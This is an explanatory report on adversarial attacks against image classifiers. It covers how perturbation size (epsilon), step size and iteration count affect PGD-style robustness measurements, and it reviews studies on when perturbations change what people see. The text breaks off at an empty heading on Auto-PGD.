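# Overtuned adversarial attacks: how perturbation size and step size can make robustness scores misleadingly low

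## What an attack measures and which settings control it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong even though the correct answer has not changed. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attacked the image classifier GoogLeNet by shifting the pixel values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007. This is the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as a "gibbon" (label from the copy of the figure in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

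Goodfellow and colleagues chose the direction of each shift using the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and its gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. They kept only the sign of each entry of the gradient, multiplied it by 0.007 and added the result to the picture. They named this one-step attack the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and attributed its success to many tiny shifts adding up. In a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results, with weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in its most damaging direction moves the sum by εmn. The damage therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. With random noise of the same size, the effects on the sum mostly cancel out.

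Researchers now run attacks like this mainly to measure how well a model withstands deliberate changes to its input. The score depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make and on how well the researcher searched for ones that make the model fail, and it is easy to mistake one effect for the other.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or refuted by a trivial test. The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The usual assumption about the attacker's knowledge is white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the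 model completely, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients.

An attack needs a limit on what the attacker may change. Without one, the attacker could flip bits in the model's weights or repaint a picture of a panda until it showed a gibbon, and we would learn nothing about the classifier from a wrong answer. For images, the limit is usually on the distance between the original picture x and the altered picture x + δ. The perturbation δ (delta) is the list of changes to the pixel values, and its size may be at most ε (epsilon). The pixel values of x + δ must also stay within their legal range.

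"Size" requires a norm, a rule for turning a long list of changes into one number. Two norms dominate the literature:

- The L∞ norm (L-infinity, or max norm) is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may change every value in the picture, so long as none moves by more than ε.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker has one budget for the whole picture and may spread it thinly or spend it in one place.

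An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software commonly divides by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, an L∞ epsilon of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value change by up to eight levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses an epsilon of 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes.

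An L∞ limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5 are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the L2 length of the perturbation is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. An attacker who stays within the L2 limit could change a single value by 127 levels, far outside the L∞ limit. An epsilon therefore means little without its norm and scale. The norm also matters when judging whether an attack has broken a defence. If the defence's designers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues hold that an attacker who succeeds with L∞ changes below 0.1 has learned something useful about the system but has not refuted the claim.

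### How PGD searches

Within the limit there are far too many possible perturbations to try them all, so attacks search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual yardstick. It repeats the FGSM idea in smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. For the L∞ norm, in the form that Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, give it, the update is:

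δₜ₊₁ = P( δₜ + α · sign( ∇L( f(x + δₜ), y ) ) )

Reading from the inside out:

- f(x + δₜ) is the model's output on the picture as perturbed after t steps, y is the correct label, and L is the loss.
- ∇L is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixel values. Taking its sign reduces each entry to +1 or −1 (or 0 in the rare case of an exactly zero entry), so the size of the gradient has no influence on how far a value moves.
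- α (alpha) is the step size, the distance each value moves in one iteration.
- P is the projection, which brings the perturbation back to the nearest permitted one.

The name says "descent" although the attack climbs, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

Suppose a pixel value starts at level 100 and the attack uses the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, an epsilon of 8 levels and a step size of 2. If the gradient stays positive, four steps raise the value to 108. A fifth would raise it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. This projection, used for L∞, clips each value separately. An L2 attack steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs, and its projection scales the whole perturbation down to length epsilon whenever it gets longer than that.

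The researcher also chooses how many iterations to run and where to begin. PGD can start from the original picture or from a random point inside the permitted region. With random restarts, the researcher runs the search several times from different random points and counts the model as failing on that picture if any run succeeds. This reduces the risk that the attack fails only because a single run got stuck at a low local maximum of the loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different perturbations but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better than PGD.

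The conjecture has not held up as a general rule. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the loss it maximizes. They address the first problem with a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically. The second problem arises because the attacker wants a wrong answer, but whether an answer is right or wrong has no useful gradient. The attack therefore increases a smoother quantity, usually cross-entropy, which doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that this mismatch by itself leads common attacks to overestimate robustness.

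An experiment by Croce and Hein shows how badly PGD can overestimate robustness. In a published CIFAR-10 model, rounding had turned nearly every entry of the gradient into zero, so PGD had nothing to follow. Croce and Hein divided the model's ten class scores by a constant, which left its decisions unchanged because the highest score stayed the highest. This rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Researchers call the original problem gradient masking: adversarial examples exist, but the gradients are useless to an attacker.

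### Robust accuracy and why an attack only bounds it

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. In the strict definition that Croce and colleagues use for *RobustBench*, an input counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted perturbation.

No attack computes that quantity. Finding it exactly is intractable in general, and for these norms it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient method for it is known. An attack delivers something more lopsided. When it finds an adversarial example within the limits, that settles the matter for that picture, since anyone can feed the example to the model and check. When it finds none, either none exists or the search missed it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 pictures have an adversarial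 example within epsilon and the attack finds 400 of them. The reported robust accuracy is then at least 10 percentage points above the true one. It can never fall below the true one, because the attack cannot find what is not there. That is why researchers describe the result of an attack as an upper bound. (Certified methods work from the other side and prove a lower bound, often a very loose one.)

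For a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack, the bound changed with the attack used. The network's clean accuracy was 87.3%. With epsilon fixed at 8 levels, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. All three tests used the same network, so its true robust accuracy was the same in each, at most 45.8%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, another of their networks scored 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from a single start and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

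Published robustness scores have often been much too high. Croce and Hein attacked more than 50 published models with a set of different attacks and combined the results. For all but one model, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

The reported score is an upper bound on true robustness only if the attack stays within its limits. If a perturbation is larger than epsilon, the failure it causes falls outside the definition of robustness, and counting it can push the score below the true value.

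### Settings of the question and settings of the search

Epsilon, the maximum perturbation size, is part of the definition of what an attack measures. For a given model and test set, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under every L∞ change of up to 8/255 has one true value. Raising the limit to 16/255 defines a different quantity, whose value can only be equal or lower. The step size, number of iterations and number of restarts are not part of either definition, but they affect how close the measured score comes to the true value. Carlini and colleagues make the same distinction when they argue that a threat model must not constrain the attacker's approach, because few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

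| Setting, when the researcher raises it | Part of | True robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | the question | falls or stays the same | should fall or stay the same |
| Step size | the search | unchanged | may move either way |
| Iterations | the search | unchanged | falls or stays the same |
| Restarts | the search | unchanged | falls or stays the same |

The entries for iterations and restarts hold when the researcher extends the same search and counts a picture as a failure if any perturbation along the way fooled the model. When two attacks on one model use the same epsilon and both stay within the limits, the lower score is closer to the model's true robustness at that epsilon. Scores at different epsilons don't conflict, because they measure robustness to perturbations of different maximum sizes.

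### Overtuned and undertuned attacks

An undertuned attack is one whose settings make it miss adversarial examples that exist, so the model looks more robust than it is. For example, FGSM on the CIFAR-10 network above missed adversarial examples that the 20-step attack found for at least 10% of the test images. Croce and colleagues name a poor step size and too few iterations as typical causes.

An overtuned attack errs in the other direction. Its settings are so aggressive that its result no longer measures what the evaluation was meant to measure, typically because nearly every model scores close to zero. The most obvious cause is an excessive epsilon. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed, if only by replacing the image with a real one from another class. The best and worst classifiers would therefore both score zero.

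Large steps produce misleadingly low robustness scores only when the projection is missing or faulty, because the final perturbation can then be larger than the stated epsilon. If the projection works, every perturbation the attack tries lies within epsilon, however long the steps, and every failure it finds is real. Steps that are too long can still make the search less effective, which is undertuning.

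A score near zero does not by itself show that an attack is overtuned, because models that were not trained to resist attack are that fragile. Using FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues drove a simple classifier to an error rate of 99.9%, on digits that people can still read easily. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier with a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and PGD typically needed three iterations to fool it.

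"Overtuned" is an informal word here, and documented uses of it for adversarial attacks are hard to find. Researchers tend to describe the fault directly. For example, Croce and colleagues list "excessively large perturbations" among the shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

The similar word "overtuning" does have a technical meaning in hyperparameter optimization, the automated search for good training settings. The search scores each configuration on validation data and keeps the best so far. Because validation scores are noisy, it can replace a better configuration with one that scored higher by chance. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines overtuning as the error of the currently selected configuration on unseen data, minus the lowest such error among all configurations selected up to that point. The paper reanalysed published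 tuning runs, excluding those where tuning had barely improved on the starting configuration. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the final configuration did worse on unseen data than the starting one.

Overtuning in Schneider and colleagues' sense is a failure to generalize. An attack with too large an epsilon doesn't have this problem, because it succeeds on new pictures as easily as on old ones. An attack could still be overtuned in their sense if a researcher picked its step size by trial on a few pictures and that step size then did worse on the full test set. The attack would miss adversarial examples in the test set, so in this report's terms it would be undertuned.

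## Choosing the perturbation size

A careful search can't make up for a badly chosen epsilon. Almost every model passes when epsilon is very small, but when it is very large, the attacker can change a picture so much that it no longer belongs to its original class. The classifier is then penalized for mistakes that a person would also make. Evidence about how large is too large comes from geometry and from experiments in which people label attacked pictures.

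### When no classifier can succeed

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker has an L∞ epsilon of 0.5. Every possible value lies within 0.5 of the middle of the range, so the attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. Carlini and colleagues point out that no classifier can then do better than random guessing. A deterministic classifier, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same input, gives the grey picture only one label. If the test set contains ten classes in equal numbers, that label is correct for a tenth of the pictures, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. A reported score above 10% at this epsilon would prove that the attack had missed adversarial examples.

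An attacker can often turn two pictures into the same image with a much smaller perturbation than it would take to turn both grey. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value, their average lies within ε of both, so the attacker can reach it from either one. The classifier has to give that average a single label, which will be wrong for at least one of the two pictures. The same argument works for the L2 norm when the pictures are at most 2ε apart in that norm.

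Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used this idea to work out the best score that any classifier could reach on two classes. Imagine a test set of 100 cats and 100 dogs. Draw a line between a cat and a dog whenever the attacker can turn both into the same picture. Then choose as many lines as possible without using any picture twice. Each chosen pair costs every classifier at least one error, so if the largest possible choice has 30 pairs, at least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong and robust accuracy is at most 85%. For two equally common classes the general formula is:

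lowest possible error = (1 − C) / 2

Here C is the share of each class left without a partner after the best possible pairing, which is 0.7 in the example. It is a special case of an optimal transport cost. If C is 1, the attacker cannot confuse any pair, so zero error is possible. If C is 0, every picture has a partner and the best classifier does no better than a coin toss. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier always reaches the bound, though there may be no known way to train it. They suggest using the bound to judge whether a given epsilon is large or small. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the analysis to many classes and to losses such as cross-entropy.

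Measured scores can break these rules when the attack's search fails. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers that read marked ballots, describes a network whose measured accuracy rose from 0% at an epsilon of 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255, although true robust accuracy cannot rise as epsilon grows.

### How far apart the classes are

Whether the midpoint argument applies at a realistic epsilon depends on how close pictures of different classes are to each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this in four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each training and test picture, they found the L∞ distance to the nearest training picture with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, beside the epsilon they treat as typical. The last column is half the smallest training distance, which is the smallest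 epsilon at which perturbations can make two training pictures with different labels identical.

| Dataset | Typical epsilon | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Closest training pair meets at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
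| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Yang and colleagues first removed a few images that appeared twice with different labels. SVHN had one, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and Restricted ImageNet had three, each labelled as both cat and dog. The distance between the two copies is zero, so no classifier can get both right, even without an attacker.

In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes become identical only if each is perturbed by about 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. Most images are much farther from any image in another class. The average distance from a training image to its nearest neighbour in another class is 0.479, and half that distance is about 61/255.

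Yang and colleagues also proved the converse of the midpoint argument. If pictures of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, a classifier with perfect robust accuracy at epsilon r exists. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a cat picture by at most r, the result is still within r of a cat and at least 2r − r = r from any picture in another class. "Cat" therefore remains the nearest class, although it can tie with another class if the picture moves by exactly r.

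Real networks can represent such a classifier. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the test pictures included in its training data scored 99.99% under attack at an epsilon of 0.031. Training on the test pictures would invalidate a normal evaluation, but here it was done only to show that such a network can exist. Among networks that had not seen the test pictures, those trained with the three most effective methods scored between 38% and 50%, and an undefended network scored 0.00%. The geometry of CIFAR-10 does not make that zero unavoidable, since another network of the same design can score almost 100% at the same epsilon.

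These distances can show that an epsilon is too large, but not that it is small enough. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 pictures, and someone with a pixel editor could probably draw a dog much closer to a given cat than any dog in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern the pictures people have collected, not every picture that could occur.

Class separation distances are also a poor guide to choosing epsilon for training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) compared the epsilon suggested by class separation with the training epsilon that gave the best overall accuracy. The best epsilon was about twice the suggested value on a two-dimensional toy dataset and less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

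### When people see a different class

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for images missing from the dataset in which a small perturbation changes what a person sees but not the model's answer. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Their program took an MNIST digit, searched the dataset for the most similar digit of another class (allowing for slight rotations and shifts), and altered the original to resemble it as closely as epsilon permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit.

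They showed the results to 40 people. Each person labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original one. Everyone agreed on the labels of 98 out of 100 unaltered digits. At an epsilon of 0.3, the limit for which Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the human editor on 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the editor on 88%. The gap at 0.4 suggests that the program's figures underestimate how many digits an attacker could really change.

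An epsilon this large can make a bad classifier look good. One published MNIST defence came with a proof that its accuracy stays at 87% or above under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. Consistent with the proof, the model gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 altered digits. But it agreed with what people now saw on only 63% of them, and on only 12% of the 50 handmade digits. The proof is correct, but its premise that a change of 0.4 leaves the digit the same is false. At that epsilon, a classifier counts as robust if it still answers "3" when a 3 has become a 5, and as broken if it correctly notices the change.

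Adversarial training made networks worse at recognizing these changes of class. Among the digits that people judged to have changed class at a perturbation size of 0.3, an undefended network's labels matched people's on 33% of them, while those of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 matched on none of them.

Lowering epsilon helps, but no value is right for every picture. Tramèr and colleagues used an L2 perturbation of length 19 to replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. Random noise of the same length was invisible. A limit of 19 therefore allows a change of subject, and a limit low enough to prevent it also rules out much harmless noise. A better distance measure would always place pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues show that finding such a measure is as hard as the original classification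 problem, because anyone who had it could classify a new picture perfectly by looking up its nearest labelled neighbour.

Perturbations become too large at smaller sizes for colour photographs than for digits. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures, and others in which changes of 32/255 could blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. According to Carlini and colleagues, most CIFAR-10 pictures become completely unrecognizable at 0.2, or 51/255.

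Researchers long assumed that the usual perturbation size, 8/255, was safe. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using the most robust CIFAR-10 network they could train. They attacked it at 8/255 with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks. The network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 pictures correctly and got 2,629 wrong. Three members of the research team then labelled those 2,629 attacked pictures, marking their confidence in each answer as high or low, and afterwards labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, also labelled the attacked pictures.

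The participants' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones. The researchers called a picture valid if two of the four participants had labelled it correctly, or if one had done so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid, more than a quarter of the network's apparent failures. In 39% of these, most of the participants made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a bird in a picture labelled cat. The others no longer showed anything clear.

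If the three people had labelled the remaining 7,371 pictures perfectly, their average score on the full attacked test set would have been about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately predicted that networks would also level off near 90%, based on how robustness grows with model and dataset size. They conclude that part of the gap between today's models and 100% cannot be closed at this epsilon.

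All these figures are rough. Three colleagues who know the dataset are a small and unusual sample, and they must have misread some of the clean pictures too, so the attack does not explain all their errors. The count also comes from attacks on only one network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on networks trained for robustness fooled people more easily, presumably because such networks no longer react to faint noise, so the attacker has to alter shapes and edges instead. The same epsilon probably produces far fewer invalid pictures against an undefended network.

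Even if the count of 727 invalid pictures is accurate, they make up only 7% of the test set. At 8/255, invalid pictures can lower a strong model's score by several points, but they cannot explain a score near zero.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) makes the stronger claim, on less evidence, that successful attacks within the 8/255 limit "not infrequently" change what people see as well as what the model predicts. The note is mainly about a coding error that let other researchers' perturbations exceed that limit, but Fort noticed the effect when he attacked the same type of defence with the limit properly enforced. In November 2024 he showed two of these pictures to a lecture audience at EPFL in Lausanne, with a short list of classes to choose from. Like the model, the audience mostly took an altered house for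 a road and an altered sea for a mountain.

Fort concludes that the field should reconsider how it measures robustness. But he picked the two pictures himself, the short list made agreement easier, and he doesn't report how large the audience was or what share of it agreed. His demonstration shows that a change of 8/255 can alter what people see in some pictures, but not how often this happens. Bartoldson and colleagues had already found the same effect with 2,629 pictures.

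### Rules for setting epsilon

An attack meant to test a published claim should use the epsilon stated in that claim, because an attack outside the defence's stated threat model can't refute it. A near-zero score at the stated epsilon does count against the claim, even if that epsilon is large. For example, the designers of logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training (training on attacked examples), chose a large epsilon of 16/255 and claimed 27.9% accuracy on small ImageNet pictures. Other researchers reduced the accuracy to 0.6% at the same epsilon.

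This rule cannot show that the stated epsilon was worth defending against. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask designers to justify any limit they place on the attacker, and note that perturbation size hardly matters in some applications. For example, a malware author can change a file as much as they like, provided it still does its damage and gets past the detector.

When they have no specific claim to test, many researchers choose epsilon based on what people can see. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a method for fast adversarial training, uses 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue so that the changes are imperceptible and don't alter the true label. It uses the customary 8/255 for everything else. *Busting the Paper Ballot* treats changes below 8/255 as unnoticeable on a screen and changes below 16/255 as unnoticeable on a physical ballot. Visibility is a sensible criterion for an application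 like voting, where an official may look at the ballot.

A norm limit is a poor guide to how visible a perturbation is, though. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for programs that detect AI-generated images, measured the distortion from its attacks using a structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical pictures. The average was 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and the paper avoids calling any of these perturbations imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.89 for its own attack at 8/255. On LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, that attack changed pictures about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing, and roughly ten times as much as saving a near-lossless JPEG copy. The change was visible on close inspection in a minority of the pictures.

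A perturbation can be visible without changing the class of an image. People can see that someone has tampered with a photograph of a dog and still see a dog. Measuring robust accuracy only requires that the perturbation leave the true class unchanged, so a limit based on visibility will often be stricter than necessary.

Both approaches work poorly for attacks that do something other than add a bounded amount to each pixel. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces attacks that cover a picture with artificial fog or snow, warp it, or tamper with its JPEG compression. Each attack has its own epsilon in its own units, and the useful range for one of them is 6.25 to 3,200. An evaluator who picks these values by intuition can make any of the attacks look highly effective or harmless.

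Kang and colleagues calibrate each attack against networks trained to resist it. The smallest epsilon they consider is the largest at which such a network still performs about as well as an ordinary network does on clean pictures (within 3 points of 87%, on a 100-class version of ImageNet). The largest is the first that either pushes the trained network below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people. Between these ends they double epsilon repeatedly and record the best accuracy that any of the trained networks achieves at each value. They then keep the six values at which these accuracies come closest to the ones for the standard L∞ attack. A model's score against the attack is:

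UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at the six values) / (sum of the best trained accuracies at the same values)

A UAR (unforeseen adversarial robustness) of 100 means that the model does as well as networks trained for that very attack. The denominator comes from those networks, which withstand the attack, so a UAR near zero means that the model failed where others are known to succeed. Testing a range of epsilons also guards against choosing one that is too small. Kang and colleagues show a network trained against L2 attacks that seems to resist slight warping but fails when the warping is stronger. The procedure required training 48 networks, and it ties the scale to the architecture and training methods of 2019. A researcher who has a single robust model can still use it to check that an epsilon is not too large for any model to withstand. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in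 *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, attacked classifiers of medical images at 4/255. Ordinary networks scored 0.04% or less, but adversarially trained ones kept between 57% and 74%, so the epsilon was clearly not too large for every model.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, wanted to know whether their new attack was better than PGD. For each model, they set epsilon so that the best attack would leave an accuracy of roughly 50%. This choice was right for their purpose, though it would be absurd in most evaluations. The table shows their results for untargeted L∞ attacks.

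| Model | Dataset | Epsilon | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | MNIST | 0.33 | 60.1% | 49.1% |
| Provable defence | MNIST | 0.15 | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| Defensive distillation | MNIST | 0.1 | 32.1% | 31.2% |
| Adversarially trained network | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Logit pairing | ImageNet (64 × 64 pixels) | 0.0015 | 53.3% | 42.5% |
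| Undefended ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.0006 | 51.0% | 37.0% |

The rule works because attacks get clearly different scores only when some pictures are hard to break and others are easy. At 8/255, any competent attack would reduce the undefended ResNet-50's accuracy to about zero, and the new attack would look no better than PGD. At 0.0006, the new attack beats PGD by 14 points. That epsilon is less than a sixth of one brightness level, so saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the perturbation. This doesn't matter when comparing two search methods on equal terms.

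The accuracies in the same table are almost useless for comparing the models' robustness, because the rule pushes every model towards 50% by design. The adversarially trained MNIST network scored lower than the provable defence (49.1% against 69.5%), but it faced perturbations more than twice as large. The epsilon column is more useful for comparison. It shows how large a perturbation it takes to break about half of the pictures, and it differs by a factor of 550 between the top and bottom rows. To compare models by their accuracy, a researcher has to give them all the same epsilon.

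### The dispute over 8/255

RobustBench's L∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 has become the default far beyond the leaderboard. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022, first circulated in 2021), Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues call AutoAttack at this setting "unrealistically strong". They argue that in practice the owner of a classifier could screen incoming images, and that an attack caught by the screening has failed.

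Lorenz and colleagues attacked an undefended network with AutoAttack and five other methods, then trained a simple detector to recognize altered pictures from their frequency patterns. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the classifier every time, but the best version of the detector that examined only the pictures caught all of its perturbations. Two older attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that works, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, also fooled the classifier every time, and the same detector missed 53% of DeepFool's perturbations and 43% of Carlini–Wagner's. AutoAttack became easier to detect as pictures got larger, so Lorenz and colleagues also doubt that results on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures carry over to practical systems. They worry that such a strong benchmark could hold back defences that would be useful in practice.

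Lorenz and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. It shows that a perturbation which uses the whole of 8/255 is easy to detect when the attack isn't designed to evade the detector. It doesn't show that such a perturbation changes the picture's true class, which would excuse a wrong answer. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that proves very little, and an attacker who knew about this detector would try to fool both it and the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues also found AutoAttack's changes too strong at smaller epsilons, which suggests that how AutoAttack uses the allowed perturbation matters at least as much as its size. Finally, "unrealistically strong" is hard to reconcile with the leaderboard, where classifiers have kept improving at this epsilon. The best models scored about 60%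 when Lorenz and colleagues wrote, and 71% before Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%.

The main argument for a fixed epsilon is that it makes results comparable. If one team reports 80% at 4/255 and another reports 60% at 8/255, nobody can tell which model is better. When everyone uses 8/255, a rise from 71% to 74% reflects a change in the models, provided the attacks are equally thorough. A convention also removes the temptation to choose the epsilon that makes a new method look best. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails against small, well-defined perturbations will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too.

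*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that testing at one epsilon can make a failed attack look like real robustness, a risk that robustness curves, which plot accuracy against epsilon, reduce. The human evidence also shows that 8/255 is slightly too large, at least for attacks on the strongest models. Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping this conventional epsilon and dropping the invalid pictures from the test set. On the 9,273 that remain, their network scores 79.49% and their estimate for people rises from about 90% to about 96%. However, the list of invalid pictures comes from attacks on one network. An attack on a different network alters each picture differently and may make other pictures invalid, so people would have to check the pictures again for each new leading model.

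## Choosing the step size and the number of iterations

For a given epsilon, the step size and the number of iterations determine how well the attack searches the permitted region. As long as the projection works, a poor choice of either can only make the measured robust accuracy too high, because it can cause the attack to miss adversarial examples but can't create false ones. If a correctly projected attack reduces accuracy to zero, the model's robust accuracy at that epsilon is therefore zero, whatever the step size.

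Without the projection, if the gradient keeps the same sign, twenty steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by 40/255, five times an epsilon of 8/255. The perturbation can also exceed epsilon if an attack runs in several stages and each stage measures epsilon from the previous stage's output. In either case, larger steps or more of them can artificially lower the robustness score.

In a correct attack, the step size multiplied by the number of iterations still needs to be large enough for the search to reach the edge of the permitted region. That distance is ε if the search starts from the original picture, but up to 2ε if it starts at a random point, which may be near the opposite edge. When ε is 8/255, seven steps of 2/255 cover 14/255, slightly less than the region's full width of 16/255.

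### A model with one pixel

A toy example shows how the step size can make PGD fail. Suppose an image has a single pixel value, epsilon is 8/255, and the model gives a wrong answer only if the value rises by between 2/255 and 4/255. The loss peaks at a rise of 3/255 and falls steadily on both sides, so the gradient always points towards the peak. The table shows what PGD does in 20 steps from the original image, with changes in units of 1/255.

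| Step size | Changes tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, … 1.00 | never reaches the failing range |
| 1 | 1, 2 | succeeds on the second step |
| 5 | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | steps over the failing range every time |
| 16 | 8, −8, 8, −8, … | bounces between the two ends |

The gradient points the right way at every step in all four rows. With the smallest step, the search needs 40 iterations to reach the failing range but runs for only 20. With steps of 5 or 16, it never reaches that range, however many iterations it runs. Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, its steps don't get shorter near the peak, and it overshoots by the same distance each time.

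Random restarts help much more with a step size of 5 than with one of 16. At a step size of 5, about 44% of starting points lead into the failing range, so five restarts would reach that range about 94% of the time. At a step size of 16, the first step always ends at 8 or −8, regardless of the starting point. A restart then succeeds only if its random starting point is already in the failing range, which happens one time in eight.

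The same thing happens in real pictures whenever the step size is at least 2ε. Each pixel value may change by up to ε in either direction, so its permitted interval is 2ε wide. A step of 2ε from anywhere in that interval reaches or passes one end, and the projection returns the value to that end. After one step, every value therefore differs from its original value by exactly +ε or −ε, except those with a gradient of exactly zero and those too close to black or white to move that far. The permitted region is a cube, and the search jumps from corner to corner without testing any point in between.

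Being limited to corners is less of a handicap than the toy model suggests. The permitted region around a one-pixel picture has two corners, while the region around a CIFAR-10 picture has 2 to the power of 3,072. If the loss is nearly linear within that region, the most damaging perturbation is at a corner, which is why FGSM works at all. Very large steps are a poor choice for most models, but on some they work better than every smaller step researchers tried.

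### How Auto-PGD adjusts its steps

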